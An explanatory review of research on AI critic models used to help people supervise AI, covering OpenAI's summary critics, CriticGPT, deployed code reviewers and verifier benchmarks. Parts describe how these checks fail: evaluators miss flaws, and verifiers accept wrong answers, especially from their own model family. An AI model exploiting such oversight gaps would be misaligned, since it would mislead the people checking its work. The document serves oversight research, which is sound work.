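Evaluators found 45% of the planted flaws with the best critic's help and 27% without it, and each rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the 18-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points. Chance is then an unlikely explanation, but the true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points. Even with help, evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws.

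The contractors considered 71% of the assisted evaluators' criticisms valid, against 73% for unaided evaluators. Assisted evaluators were not noticeably less discriminating, but they made more criticisms overall, so they also made more invalid ones. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Every summary in this test contained a flaw, so the test could not measure how often critiques turn people against a sound summary.

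Evaluators who found the flaw did not always give a sensible grade either. One misleading summary said that Israeli soldiers had come to take a girl's mother, when they had come for her father. The assisted evaluator adopted the critic's correction and labeled the error critical, but graded the summary 7 out of 7. An unaided evaluator noticed the same error and gave it 5. The 7 may have been a slip, but this case would count as a success for the critic if only the number of flaws found were measured.

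This is still the study's cleanest evidence that critiques help people, because the researchers knew what there was to find. In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike, one of the study's coauthors, recommended planting flaws as a general way to measure progress in oversight. When an audience member asked whether the planted flaws were less subtle than the model's own, he acknowledged that people may plant flaws that are not hard to find. He described the benefit of assistance at that stage as "a more subtle effect" that he hoped would grow.

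### Self-critique at five sizes

In a separate experiment, each of the five models criticized its own summaries, and contractors marked each critique as helpful or not. The larger the model, the more often they found its critiques helpful.

The larger models achieved this even though their summaries were harder to fault. Contractors found no flaw in over 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest models'. Some of those summaries may still have had flaws, since the assistance experiment showed that people miss flaws in the best model's summaries. Saunders and colleagues found the same upward trend whether they counted all summaries or only those in which a contractor had found a flaw.

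The researchers also had models criticize one another's summaries and presented the results in a grid. Answer models get larger toward the right, and critics get larger toward the top. Each cell gives the share of critiques that contractors found helpful, counting only summaries with a known flaw. The share rises as the critic grows and falls as the answer model grows. Self-critiques lie on the diagonal from lower left to upper right.

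Suppose, with invented figures, that the smallest model's critiques of its own summaries are helpful 30% of the time. The largest model's critiques are helpful 70% of the time on those same summaries and 50% on its own. Using the larger critic adds 40 points and switching to the harder summaries subtracts 20, so self-critique improves by 20 points. In the real grid, the diagonal, where each model critiques its own summaries, also rises with model size, so across these five models the critics improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticize. OpenAI described this as scale improving critique-writing more than summary-writing.

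The helpfulness rate does not measure how much a critique matters or whether it adds anything to the others. In one randomly chosen example, the largest model wrote in a summary that the classical scholar Noël Oakeshott and her husband "had four children," then produced eight critiques of that summary. Contractors marked six as helpful, and all six were requests for the children's names or for the number of sons and daughters. The 75% success rate here reflects one small omission, and an evaluator who read all six critiques would learn little more than from the first.

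Contractors found the best critic's critiques helpful substantially less often than critiques written by people, which it was trained to imitate. They found them helpful more often than critiques from InstructGPT, an earlier kind of OpenAI model with no special training in criticism.

### Tasks with exact checkers

Saunders and colleagues repeated the experiment on four tasks that a program could check: addition, alphabetizing, satisfying a logical formula, and answering multiple-choice questions about a text. A valid critique had to identify a specific error, such as a wrong digit and its correction, or two neighboring words in the wrong order.

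On the four exact tasks, larger models generally wrote valid self-critiques more often when their answers contained an error, but the trend was less consistent than for summaries. It is also harder to interpret because the training differed. All five models learned to critique summaries from the same set of critiques, but for the exact tasks each model learned from errors made by a model of its own size, so the training material changed with scale.

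The researchers concluded that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend." They also did not know whether the trend would hold if they trained both the answers and the critiques with reinforcement learning. Critics outpaced answers across the five models, which were trained to imitate people, but results from one range of scale don't establish that this will continue.

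### Using critiques to revise answers

If a critique contains useful information, a model should be able to use it to improve its summary. Saunders and colleagues compared revisions that a model wrote after seeing a critique of its summary with revisions it wrote without one. The model could keep its original summary if it estimated that the revision was more likely to contain a flaw.

Both kinds of revision clearly improved the larger models' summaries but did little or nothing for those of the smaller models. When the researchers removed the option of keeping the original summary, small models did exceptionally badly at revising from a critique.

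Even for large models, revising from a critique beat revising without one only when the model first wrote several critiques and chose the one with the highest helpfulness score. Revisions based on the best of eight critiques beat the original summaries in only about 60% of comparisons. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, which takes roughly as much computation, did about as well, and writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have done better. In one example, a summary of a cricket tournament left out the winner. The chosen critique was that the summary should name the winner, and the revision based on it added a sentence saying that Sri Lanka had won. The revision written without a critique added exactly the same sentence.

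Small models may have gained little either because they wrote poor critiques or because they used critiques poorly. The 2022 experiment can't separate these explanations, since the same model wrote the critiques and made the revisions. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the answering model, the critic and the reviser one at a time. It used two families of openly available models on five tasks, including summarizing news articles. The models in the Qwen3 family ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

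Yang and colleagues found that the size of the reviser affected news summaries much more than the size of the critic. They measured coverage, the share of an article's key points that the final summary included. Coverage varied by up to 23.4 percentage points with the size of the Qwen3 reviser and by up to 8 with the size of the critic. Even the smallest critic raised coverage by about 5 points on average compared with revising without a critique.

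Small revisers often made answers worse. With the largest Qwen3 model in the other two roles, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size gave worse results than the original answers. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser had changed parts of the answer that were already right. Poor revising is therefore a likely reason the small models failed in 2022, though those models were older and had been fine-tuned for their roles, whereas Yang and colleagues gave theirs only instructions and examples.

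Yang and colleagues graded critiques by hand and found that the largest critic was better mainly because it identified more errors. It was only slightly less likely to mislead. On logic puzzles, 70% of its critiques were free of misleading advice, compared with 64% for a critic about one-fiftieth its size. The reviser did not always produce a better answer when given the extra errors. Human evaluators must also use what the critic finds, but they fail in different ways from a small language model, so these results can't replace a test with people.

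### An easy task without firm answers

People can evaluate one of these summaries unaided in about ten minutes, so the critic could save them little time and find little that they could not have found themselves. Recchia and colleagues later described topic-based summarization as relatively simple compared with problems that require sophisticated reasoning or deep expertise. A benefit found on an easy task may not extend to those harder problems.

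Summaries also have no agreed standard of correctness. When two contractors compared critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared summaries, so the agreement rate does not suggest that critiques were easier to judge. But people can disagree about which of two critiques is more helpful even when both are clearly true.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried an experiment closer to the real purpose of a critic, in which evaluators chose the better of two answers. They took the combined judgment of five unaided people as the truth and tested whether critiques brought a single evaluator closer to it. Critiques written by people improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while the model's critiques produced a small improvement that could have been noise. The researchers switched to counting flaws because this design needed much more labeling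 to show an effect.

That abandoned experiment is the closest the study came to measuring uplift. Its results are consistent with better critiques leading to better verdicts, since contractors also rated human critiques as more helpful than the model's. They do not establish this, because effects of similar size can produce one significant result and one insignificant one. The standard of truth may also have hidden some of the benefit, because an evaluator would have been counted as wrong for acting on a critique that revealed a flaw all five unaided people had missed.

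The study was an encouraging early sign that critiques can help people notice mistakes in a realistic task. But its effects were too small and its task too easy to show that people could rely on critics to supervise AI in practice.

The critics' training also limited them, because they learned only by imitating contractors and so were unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. Much of their value may have come from reminding people to be as careful as they could be. A larger model trained this way imitates human critics better, but its extra knowledge may never appear in its critiques. The study's comparison of critiquing with detecting flaws suggests that the models left some problems unstated. McAleese and colleagues later trained their critics with RLHF instead, on code from real requests to ChatGPT.

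## Code: critics across a ten-thousandfold range of compute

To build their code critic, CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues used exchanges that OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT. They kept replies that were at least half Python and treated the largest block of code in each as the answer. The answers were short, and those with planted bugs averaged about 400 tokens. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old, but the experiment is still valuable because the researchers trained critics over a ten-thousandfold range of pre-training compute and had people rate their critiques.

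### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Contractors first planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT. In the researchers' example, a function makes a list of `n` empty lists with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and a contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`. The new expression looks equivalent but produces `n` references to a single list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. The contractor also writes an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.

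Contractors could test each bug on an existing critic. The researchers asked them to plant bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. They upgraded the critic twice during the project, so ChatGPT had missed many of the bugs and an early CriticGPT had missed many others.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one consisting of the contractor's own explanations. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or spurious flaw, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, but they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful or more complete.

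Planting bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. When contractors compared critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code with no known bug, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on such comparisons did much worse, although McAleese and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than people to judge this.

The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model, then trained the critic against it with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pre-trained model, so any difference between them comes from what OpenAI did afterwards.

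### Trading coverage against spurious flaws

Reinforcement learning made the critic's claims more often right, but it also made the critic leave out more real problems. To recover some of the lost coverage, McAleese and colleagues added Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure that runs each time the critic reviews an answer.

A CriticGPT critique is a series of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. The search forces the model to begin a quotation, lets it continue in four different ways, and keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest. It then forces a further quotation onto each of those two, again with four continuations. The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the next three produces 8, which makes 28. From these the procedure picks the critique $c$ with the highest value of

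$$R(c)+\lambda N(c)$$

where $R(c)$ is the reward model's score, $N(c)$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for length that the developer sets. Suppose, with invented scores, that one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.7. With $\lambda=0.05$ the shorter critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95. With $\lambda=0.2$ the longer one wins by 1.7 to 1.4.

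The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques that quoted an average of two, three, four and five passages. The longer critiques covered more of the real problems but also contained more spurious flaws and nitpicks. A developer can therefore choose the balance without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would lead to the best ratings. They used the four-passage setting for the standard CriticGPT. Applying the same search to ChatGPT improved its coverage, but it never became as precise as CriticGPT.

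Even the standard version of CriticGPT made many unhelpful complaints. The critique that exposed the /safedir vulnerability also warned that opening the file only for reading might "create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions." McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT exaggerated the severity of its other complaints about that function and that its overall rate of nitpicks and spurious flaws was still quite high.

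### Larger critics missed fewer bugs

For the scaling experiment, the researchers trained models with between one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute and the full amount. Across this range, they compared critics trained as described above, but without the search, against ChatGPT-style models that were only prompted for a critique. All the models reviewed code with planted bugs.

Both the trained critics and the prompted ChatGPT models became less likely to miss a bug as pre-training compute rose. The trained critics missed substantially fewer bugs than the prompted models, and contractors preferred their critiques across the range of sizes.

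This trend is easier to interpret than the one for summaries, because the researchers measured size by compute and knew in advance what each critic should find. It is good evidence that larger critics are better at finding and stating flaws. But the contractors who marked these critiques had a description of the bug and only had to recognize it in the critic's wording, whereas someone reviewing an answer in ordinary work doesn't know whether there is a bug. All the critics also reviewed the same kind of code, so the experiment did not measure how self-critique changes with scale.

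### What the thirtyfold estimate assumes

McAleese and colleagues also estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times GPT-4's pre-training compute to match the full-size trained critic at catching planted bugs, though they called this extrapolation naive. By that estimate, training a model specifically to criticize helped as much as a thirtyfold increase in compute, or about one and a half of the four tenfold steps the experiment covered.

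The estimate assumes that ChatGPT's miss rate would keep falling along the same line well beyond the data, since no model in the experiment had more compute than GPT-4. It also assumes that OpenAI would not change ChatGPT's fine-tuning data or methods. Estimating how much compute a trained critic would need to match full-size ChatGPT at this task takes less extrapolation. If the two trend lines are parallel, the critic would need about a thirtieth of GPT-4's compute, which is well inside the tested range.

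The choice of bugs matters more than the shape of the line. CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, and the test also used planted bugs. The critic without search could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs, meaning those that ChatGPT had produced itself and a rater had caught, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. Measured only by coverage of natural bugs, critic training could therefore have been equivalent to a reduction in compute.

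ChatGPT had an advantage in that comparison because OpenAI had fine-tuned it with much more data and compute. McAleese and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training another version of ChatGPT with data and compute closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had better coverage and precision than that version on natural bugs. Training for critique therefore seems to help, but the figure of 30 applies to one kind of bug and one ChatGPT pipeline.

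### People working with the critic

McAleese and colleagues tested how CriticGPT affected people's work by giving some contractors a review form that already contained its comments. The contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them. They reworded comments or added their own less often. Other contractors then rated the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

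The teams wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and they reported fewer spurious flaws and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone. They did not cover more of the real problems than CriticGPT did. People working alone reported the fewest spurious flaws.

These results suggest that the critic found most of the bugs the teams reported, while people did most of the filtering of false claims. If teams with other critics split the work the same way, a critic that found more bugs would help its team find more, as long as people could still recognize the additional false claims. McAleese and colleagues could not check this because they tested teams only with the full-size critic and its search.

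#### What the 63% figure compares

The study's most quoted result is that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. In the paper's abstract, the comparison is with critiques written by people, but in OpenAI's announcement and on the technology news site The Decoder, it is with ChatGPT's critiques.

Both descriptions are correct because the two results round to the same number. An appendix to the paper reports that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. This implies that they liked ChatGPT's and people's critiques about equally on these bugs. The paper reports that, on planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to people's in more than 80% of comparisons.

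In the same appendix, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the critic alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so by this measure adding a person did not clearly improve on the critic's work.

### Answers that people had rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked as flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. Whenever the critic, again without the search, reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

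The 24% comes only from answers in which the critic had reported something, and those answers were probably worse than average. This result therefore doesn't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding problems. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, and that quarter included every answer a second rater would have marked down anyway, reviewers would have downgraded 24% of the flagged answers without reading any critiques.

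The critic probably helped both by directing people to weak answers and by showing them what was wrong. Some of the downgrades may have been mistakes, since nobody had independently established which answers were flawed. Choosing which answers deserve a second look is still useful in itself. When the researchers started with the answers whose critiques had the highest reward-model scores, they found more real problems and fewer spurious ones.

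### A direct test of people's verdicts

In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques helped people judge code correctly. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, where one solution passed the official tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code. Some saw a critique of each solution.

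The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the task was too hard for the critic, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug in a wrong solution. They used an early critic of GPT-4's size, without the search, and did not study the effect of giving it much more computation. People's accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder, so there was plenty of room for a stronger critic to improve it.

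This result deserves more weight than its place in an appendix suggests. The same study found large gains in bug-catching from critics of similar size, but no clear gain when people had to decide which program worked.

### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI put into daily use after CriticGPT. The researchers wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice." CriticGPT was given a single block of code, while the newer reviewer, part of OpenAI's Codex coding system, can search all the files in a project and run code to check suspected problems. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further.

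Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of coverage, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to be worth more than it costs. If $p$ is the probability that a comment is correct, $S$ the cost it saves when correct, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the damage from a false alarm, its expected value is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

A comment is worth making when its probability of being right, $p$, is greater than $(V+F)/(S+F)$, where $V$ is the time it takes to check, $F$ is the extra time wasted if it is a false alarm, and $S$ is the time it saves if it is right. Suppose $V$ is 10 minutes and $F$ is 5. If the bug would have taken an hour to fix later, the comment is worth making when $p$ is above about 23%. For a minor flaw that would have taken 12 minutes, $p$ must be above about 88%. A larger model that is right more often could therefore usefully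 mention smaller problems, though people would still have to read about them.

The priorities are reversed for training. Trębacz and colleagues explain that an automated checker used to train a code-writing model should catch as many mistakes as possible, and that false alarms are tolerable. They therefore treat the training checker and the reviewer that developers see as separate systems. McAleese and colleagues, by contrast, wanted one critic whose balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms they could adjust for human raters.

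The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) that Codex wrote entirely by itself. The same underlying model writes and reviews this code, so the review is a form of self-critique. Authors change the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the two rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer can still check its own model's work.

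Another of their experiments gives more reason for caution. They limited how much the reviewer could reason and tested it on serious bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer still caught a large share of the bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, but its performance dropped faster on code written by the model than on code written by people. The test varied reasoning, not model size, and excluded bugs that no earlier reviewer had noticed.

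### How often developers act on AI comments

Several companies and research groups have counted how often developers accept an AI reviewer's comments. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tool that wrote more than 54,000 comments at the software company Atlassian. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments from three products in 341 open-source projects. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a deployment at the manufacturer Beko.

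| Study | AI reviewer | What counted as acceptance | Comments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex, inside OpenAI | Author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | RovoDev | Commented lines changed in the next update | 38.7% |
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | CodeReviewBot | Developer accepted the comment | 73.8% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Copilot | Someone marked the discussion resolved | 72.9% |
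| Cynthia and colleagues | Cursor | Same | 67.2% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Codex | Same | 54.8% |

Other results are far less favorable. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers. This range is so wide that differences between products and between definitions would hide any effect of model size.

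A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a better critic. Among the comments that developers resolved, 88.6% of Codex's and 18.1% of Copilot's concerned functional defects. Copilot wrote more about documentation and alternative approaches, and its higher acceptance rate may partly reflect requests that were easy to satisfy. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) also distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem.

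In the same week of July 2025, Atlassian's developers acted on 44.45% of their colleagues' comments, so most human comments led to no change either. RovoDev's 38.7% reflects both the underlying model and a filter trained to keep the comments most likely to lead to a change in the code.

#### False alarms

Developers may leave a comment unresolved even when it is correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which developers had replied to a comment and left it unresolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice but not marked the comment as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional. The comment was simply wrong in only 67 (14%), including one that reported a grammar error in a message that was already correct.

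That percentage can't be generalized to all AI comments, because developers had replied to only about 7% of the unresolved ones. They may have silently ignored many more false alarms. Chowdhury and colleagues searched the comments on 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed for words connected with serious problems. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments contained any. Keywords are a crude test, though, and abandoned pull requests are not a fair sample of all reviews.

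#### Time and workload

At Atlassian, pull requests with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, compared with 20.73 hours for those without, and received about 36% fewer human comments. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but median completion times across the company also fell after the tool's wider release. At Beko, the average completion time rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced its AI reviewer.

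Neither company assigned the tool at random. Meta did randomly assign a related tool, which suggests code to fix problems that human reviewers have pointed out. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, found that reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers stopped to check the AI's suggestions. Meta then showed the suggestions only to the code's authors, and the delay disappeared. The paper compares a "small" and a "large" model, but both have 70 billion parameters and the names refer to the amount of training data.

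*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers. Respondents reported that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it were no less likely to have trouble keeping up with the volume of code to review than those who didn't.

### Does model size matter in current code review?

None of these field studies varied the model's size while keeping the rest of the tool the same. The closest recent comparison, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026), had no human users. It tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger, more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 150 code changes. Haiku found 29.3% of the known problems and Sonnet found 24.8%, but 55.8% of Sonnet's comments were correct, compared with 48.6% of Haiku's.

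Kumar and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the smaller model, Haiku, is the better reviewer. Haiku made more comments than Sonnet, so it found more problems and raised more false alarms. This is the same tradeoff that McAleese and colleagues controlled with their length bonus. Sonnet did better when Kumar and colleagues gave more weight to severe problems. The two models also come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

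In their results, every model did worse on real code. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines coverage and precision, the best model scored 0.847 on small changes with planted bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests. The labels may explain part of this drop, since the researchers identified the real bugs automatically from the lines that a fix had changed. The real changes were also about twenty times as long, and critics that do well on short snippets may struggle with changes of that length.

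### People with a mediocre review and a perfect one

A controlled experiment comes closer to testing whether a better critic leads to better human reviews, although it too used only one model. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in twelve small programs and had 29 developers review them. For each program, some developers worked alone, some started from a review by GPT-4, and some started from a review that pointed out every planted problem. The researchers wrote the last review themselves but told participants it was automatic.

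GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. They reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor. With the perfect review, developers typically reported all the planted problems. Neither kind of review saved developers time, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

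Developers probably did no better with GPT-4 because they concentrated on the lines it had commented on and searched less elsewhere. When that happens, a critic that finds fewer problems than its user would have found alone can fail to help, even if most of its comments are right. The perfect review shows that a good enough critic can help people greatly, at least when it raises no false alarms. Tufano and colleagues did not test reviews that found, say, 60% or 80% of the problems, so it is unclear how much better than its user a critic must be to improve the user's reviews.

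## Finding flaws: automated and expert tests of critics

Tests without human users are cheap enough to run on dozens of models of different sizes. In most of them, the model judges only whether an answer is right, because a program can check that verdict against the known answer. A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so these tests probably overstate how often a critic could show a person the real flaw.

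### The first comparisons

In 2023 most language models could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 answers to school mathematics problems, programming exercises and questions that invite common misconceptions. They had models analyze each answer and then judge it correct or incorrect. One problem was to find the price per razor when a shopper with a $2 coupon gets two packs of four razors, priced at $4 a pack, in a buy-one-get-one-free offer. The answer included the price of both packs and gave 75 cents. The largest version of PaLM-2, a Google model of the time, pointed out that the second pack was free and got 25 cents.

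Medium and smaller models did about as well as guessing. The largest PaLM-2 did clearly better on mathematics and misconceptions but scored only 54% on code.

Luo and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. For mathematics and misconceptions, they picked the wrong answer that models gave most often, and for code they picked faulty programs that passed most of the tests. They also preferred questions on which models switched between two answers. All the models except ChatGPT were only pre-trained and had to learn the task from a few examples in the prompt. The near-chance scores therefore do not establish a minimum size for a useful critic today.

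Luo and colleagues also tested critics of each size on answers from models of each size. Larger critics were generally good at judging the answers of smaller models. When models judged their own answers, the larger ones did better on mathematics, but models of every size stayed near chance on misconceptions. The researchers' explanation is that a model can catch an arithmetic slip by redoing the sum, but a model that has absorbed a misconception will apply it both when answering and when checking.

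### Larger verifiers are more accurate but not always stricter

More recent models show a clearer benefit from size. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to specialized science questions. Each model solved the problems and also verified other models' solutions. Within a model family, larger verifiers gave more correct verdicts and rejected fewer correct answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted followed no steady trend and often rose with size.

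For oversight, the share of wrong answers accepted is the more important figure, because an evaluator hears nothing about the flaws in an answer that the critic accepts. Lu and colleagues therefore prefer a measure they call verifier gain, the amount by which accepted answers are more often correct than answers in general:

$$\text{gain}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})-P(\text{correct})$$

A developer would get this improvement by letting the answer model try again until the verifier accepted an answer. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of answers are correct. A small verifier accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, while a large one accepts 98% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

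| | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers caught | Accepted answers that are correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small verifier | 78.0% | 70% | 91.4% | 11.4 points |
| Large verifier | 86.4% | 40% | 86.7% | 6.7 points |

The large verifier has higher accuracy because most answers are correct and it accepts nearly all of those, but it misses twice as many wrong answers. A benchmark that reports only accuracy could therefore show critics improving steadily with size even as they become less useful for finding flaws.

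Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, and that better problem-solvers gained no more than weaker ones. Song and colleagues had earlier found that the benefit of self-checking grew with pre-training compute, but they tested older models. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

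### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. Its size depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that verification brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on questions of fact. A finished Sudoku is far quicker to check than to solve, but checking who won a battle takes much the same knowledge as answering the question.

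A gap can still open between recognizing and recalling facts while a model is learning them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models of several sizes on invented facts and tested them along the way. The models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce it, and at some points they recognized facts well above chance but could recall almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, and it closed faster in larger models, though one model with 3.8 billion parameters kept it throughout.

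A model that has seen a fact only a few times may therefore be able to catch an error about that fact even if it would make the same error itself. Larger models seem to pass through this stage sooner, and the factual errors they still make afterward are more likely to concern facts they can neither recall nor recognize. Self-critique would help little with those errors, but a different critic that had learned the facts could still catch them.

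### Hard problems and plausible errors

A larger critic is often better at checking solutions because it is better at solving problems. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging. On problems of medium difficulty, a verifier's accuracy rose almost linearly with its ability to solve problems. On hard problems, accuracy leveled off at around 65% in mathematics and hardly rose on tests of knowledge and verbal reasoning.

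One reason is that verifiers get hard problems wrong themselves and then reject correct solutions that differ from their own. In 39% of the mistaken rejections on hard problems, the verifier made this kind of error in its reasoning. Such a critic would report a flaw that doesn't exist and support it with a wrong calculation, which an evaluator might find hard to dismiss.

Verifiers also catch far fewer of the mistakes made by strong answer models. Weak models contradict themselves or make surface errors, which a verifier can spot without understanding the whole solution. Strong models more often make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors in the solutions and found fewer of them as the answer models became more capable.

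GPT-4o's advantage over the 7-billion-parameter verifier also depended on how hard the problems were. GPT-4o was clearly better only on problems of medium difficulty. The two were almost equally useful on the easiest problems, where both recognized correct answers, and on the hardest, where neither helped much. A developer who tested critics at only one level of difficulty could therefore conclude that size matters a great deal or hardly at all.

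*Hard2Verify* (2025) extends the comparison to advanced mathematics. People spent over 500 hours marking the individual steps of leading models' solutions to recent, open-ended problems. The researchers tested 29 critics, including models built specifically to score steps. One of these, with 72 billion parameters, had held the best score on an earlier benchmark for locating errors, at 78.3, but scored 37.3 on the new problems. Most open-source critics also scored lower than the closed ones.

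The new benchmark has harder problems and stronger answer models, so either could explain the drop. The critics and solutions date from 2025, and newer models are better at both critiquing and solving. But the result shows that a good score on simple mistakes can be a poor guide to how well a critic will do on the best models' work.

### Shared blind spots

Lu and colleagues used twelve models from four families to test whether critics share the blind spots of the models they check. They converted each model's solutions into numerical vectors and measured how similar each pair of models' solutions were. Both within and across families, a model accepted another's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more similar.

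It is harder to say whether similar strength alone gives models the same blind spots. Two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are right, and a strong model's errors are harder for any verifier to catch, so part of the correlation may reflect the strength of the answer model. The results for model families are more direct. Strong problem-solvers were more likely than weak ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

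For a developer, this means that a model from another family may catch more flaws in the largest available model's output than the largest model would itself. Lu and colleagues averaged over many pairs of models, so the comparison doesn't show how much smaller the other model could be and still be the better critic.

### Training and computation

Two critics of the same size can differ greatly because developers trained them differently. Lu and colleagues compared base Qwen models with versions of the same size that had received further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8% in the Qwen2.5 family and 35% in Qwen3. It also made the models better at verifying answers from other model families. When they checked their own answers, however, they accepted more wrong ones and the gain from checking fell.

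Developers can also train a model specifically to criticize. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, built a set of 76,321 critiques of mathematics solutions. To get flawed solutions with errors in known places, they sometimes made the answer model continue a correct solution more randomly from a chosen step, and sometimes told it to insert a particular kind of mistake. GPT-4o then wrote the critiques, often guided by a correct solution or the location of the error.

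One example task was to count the positive whole numbers $x$ for which $x^2+4x+4<20$. The solution rewrote the condition as $(x+2)^2<16$. According to the critique, the factoring was correct but the 20 had been wrongly changed to 16. The answer model then found the correct count of two.

Xi and colleagues tested each critique of a flawed solution by having the answer model use it to revise the solution ten times. They kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were correct. Critics trained on the remaining examples helped most on difficult questions. These critics also raised the highest accuracy the answer model could reach by producing many solutions and taking the most common answer.

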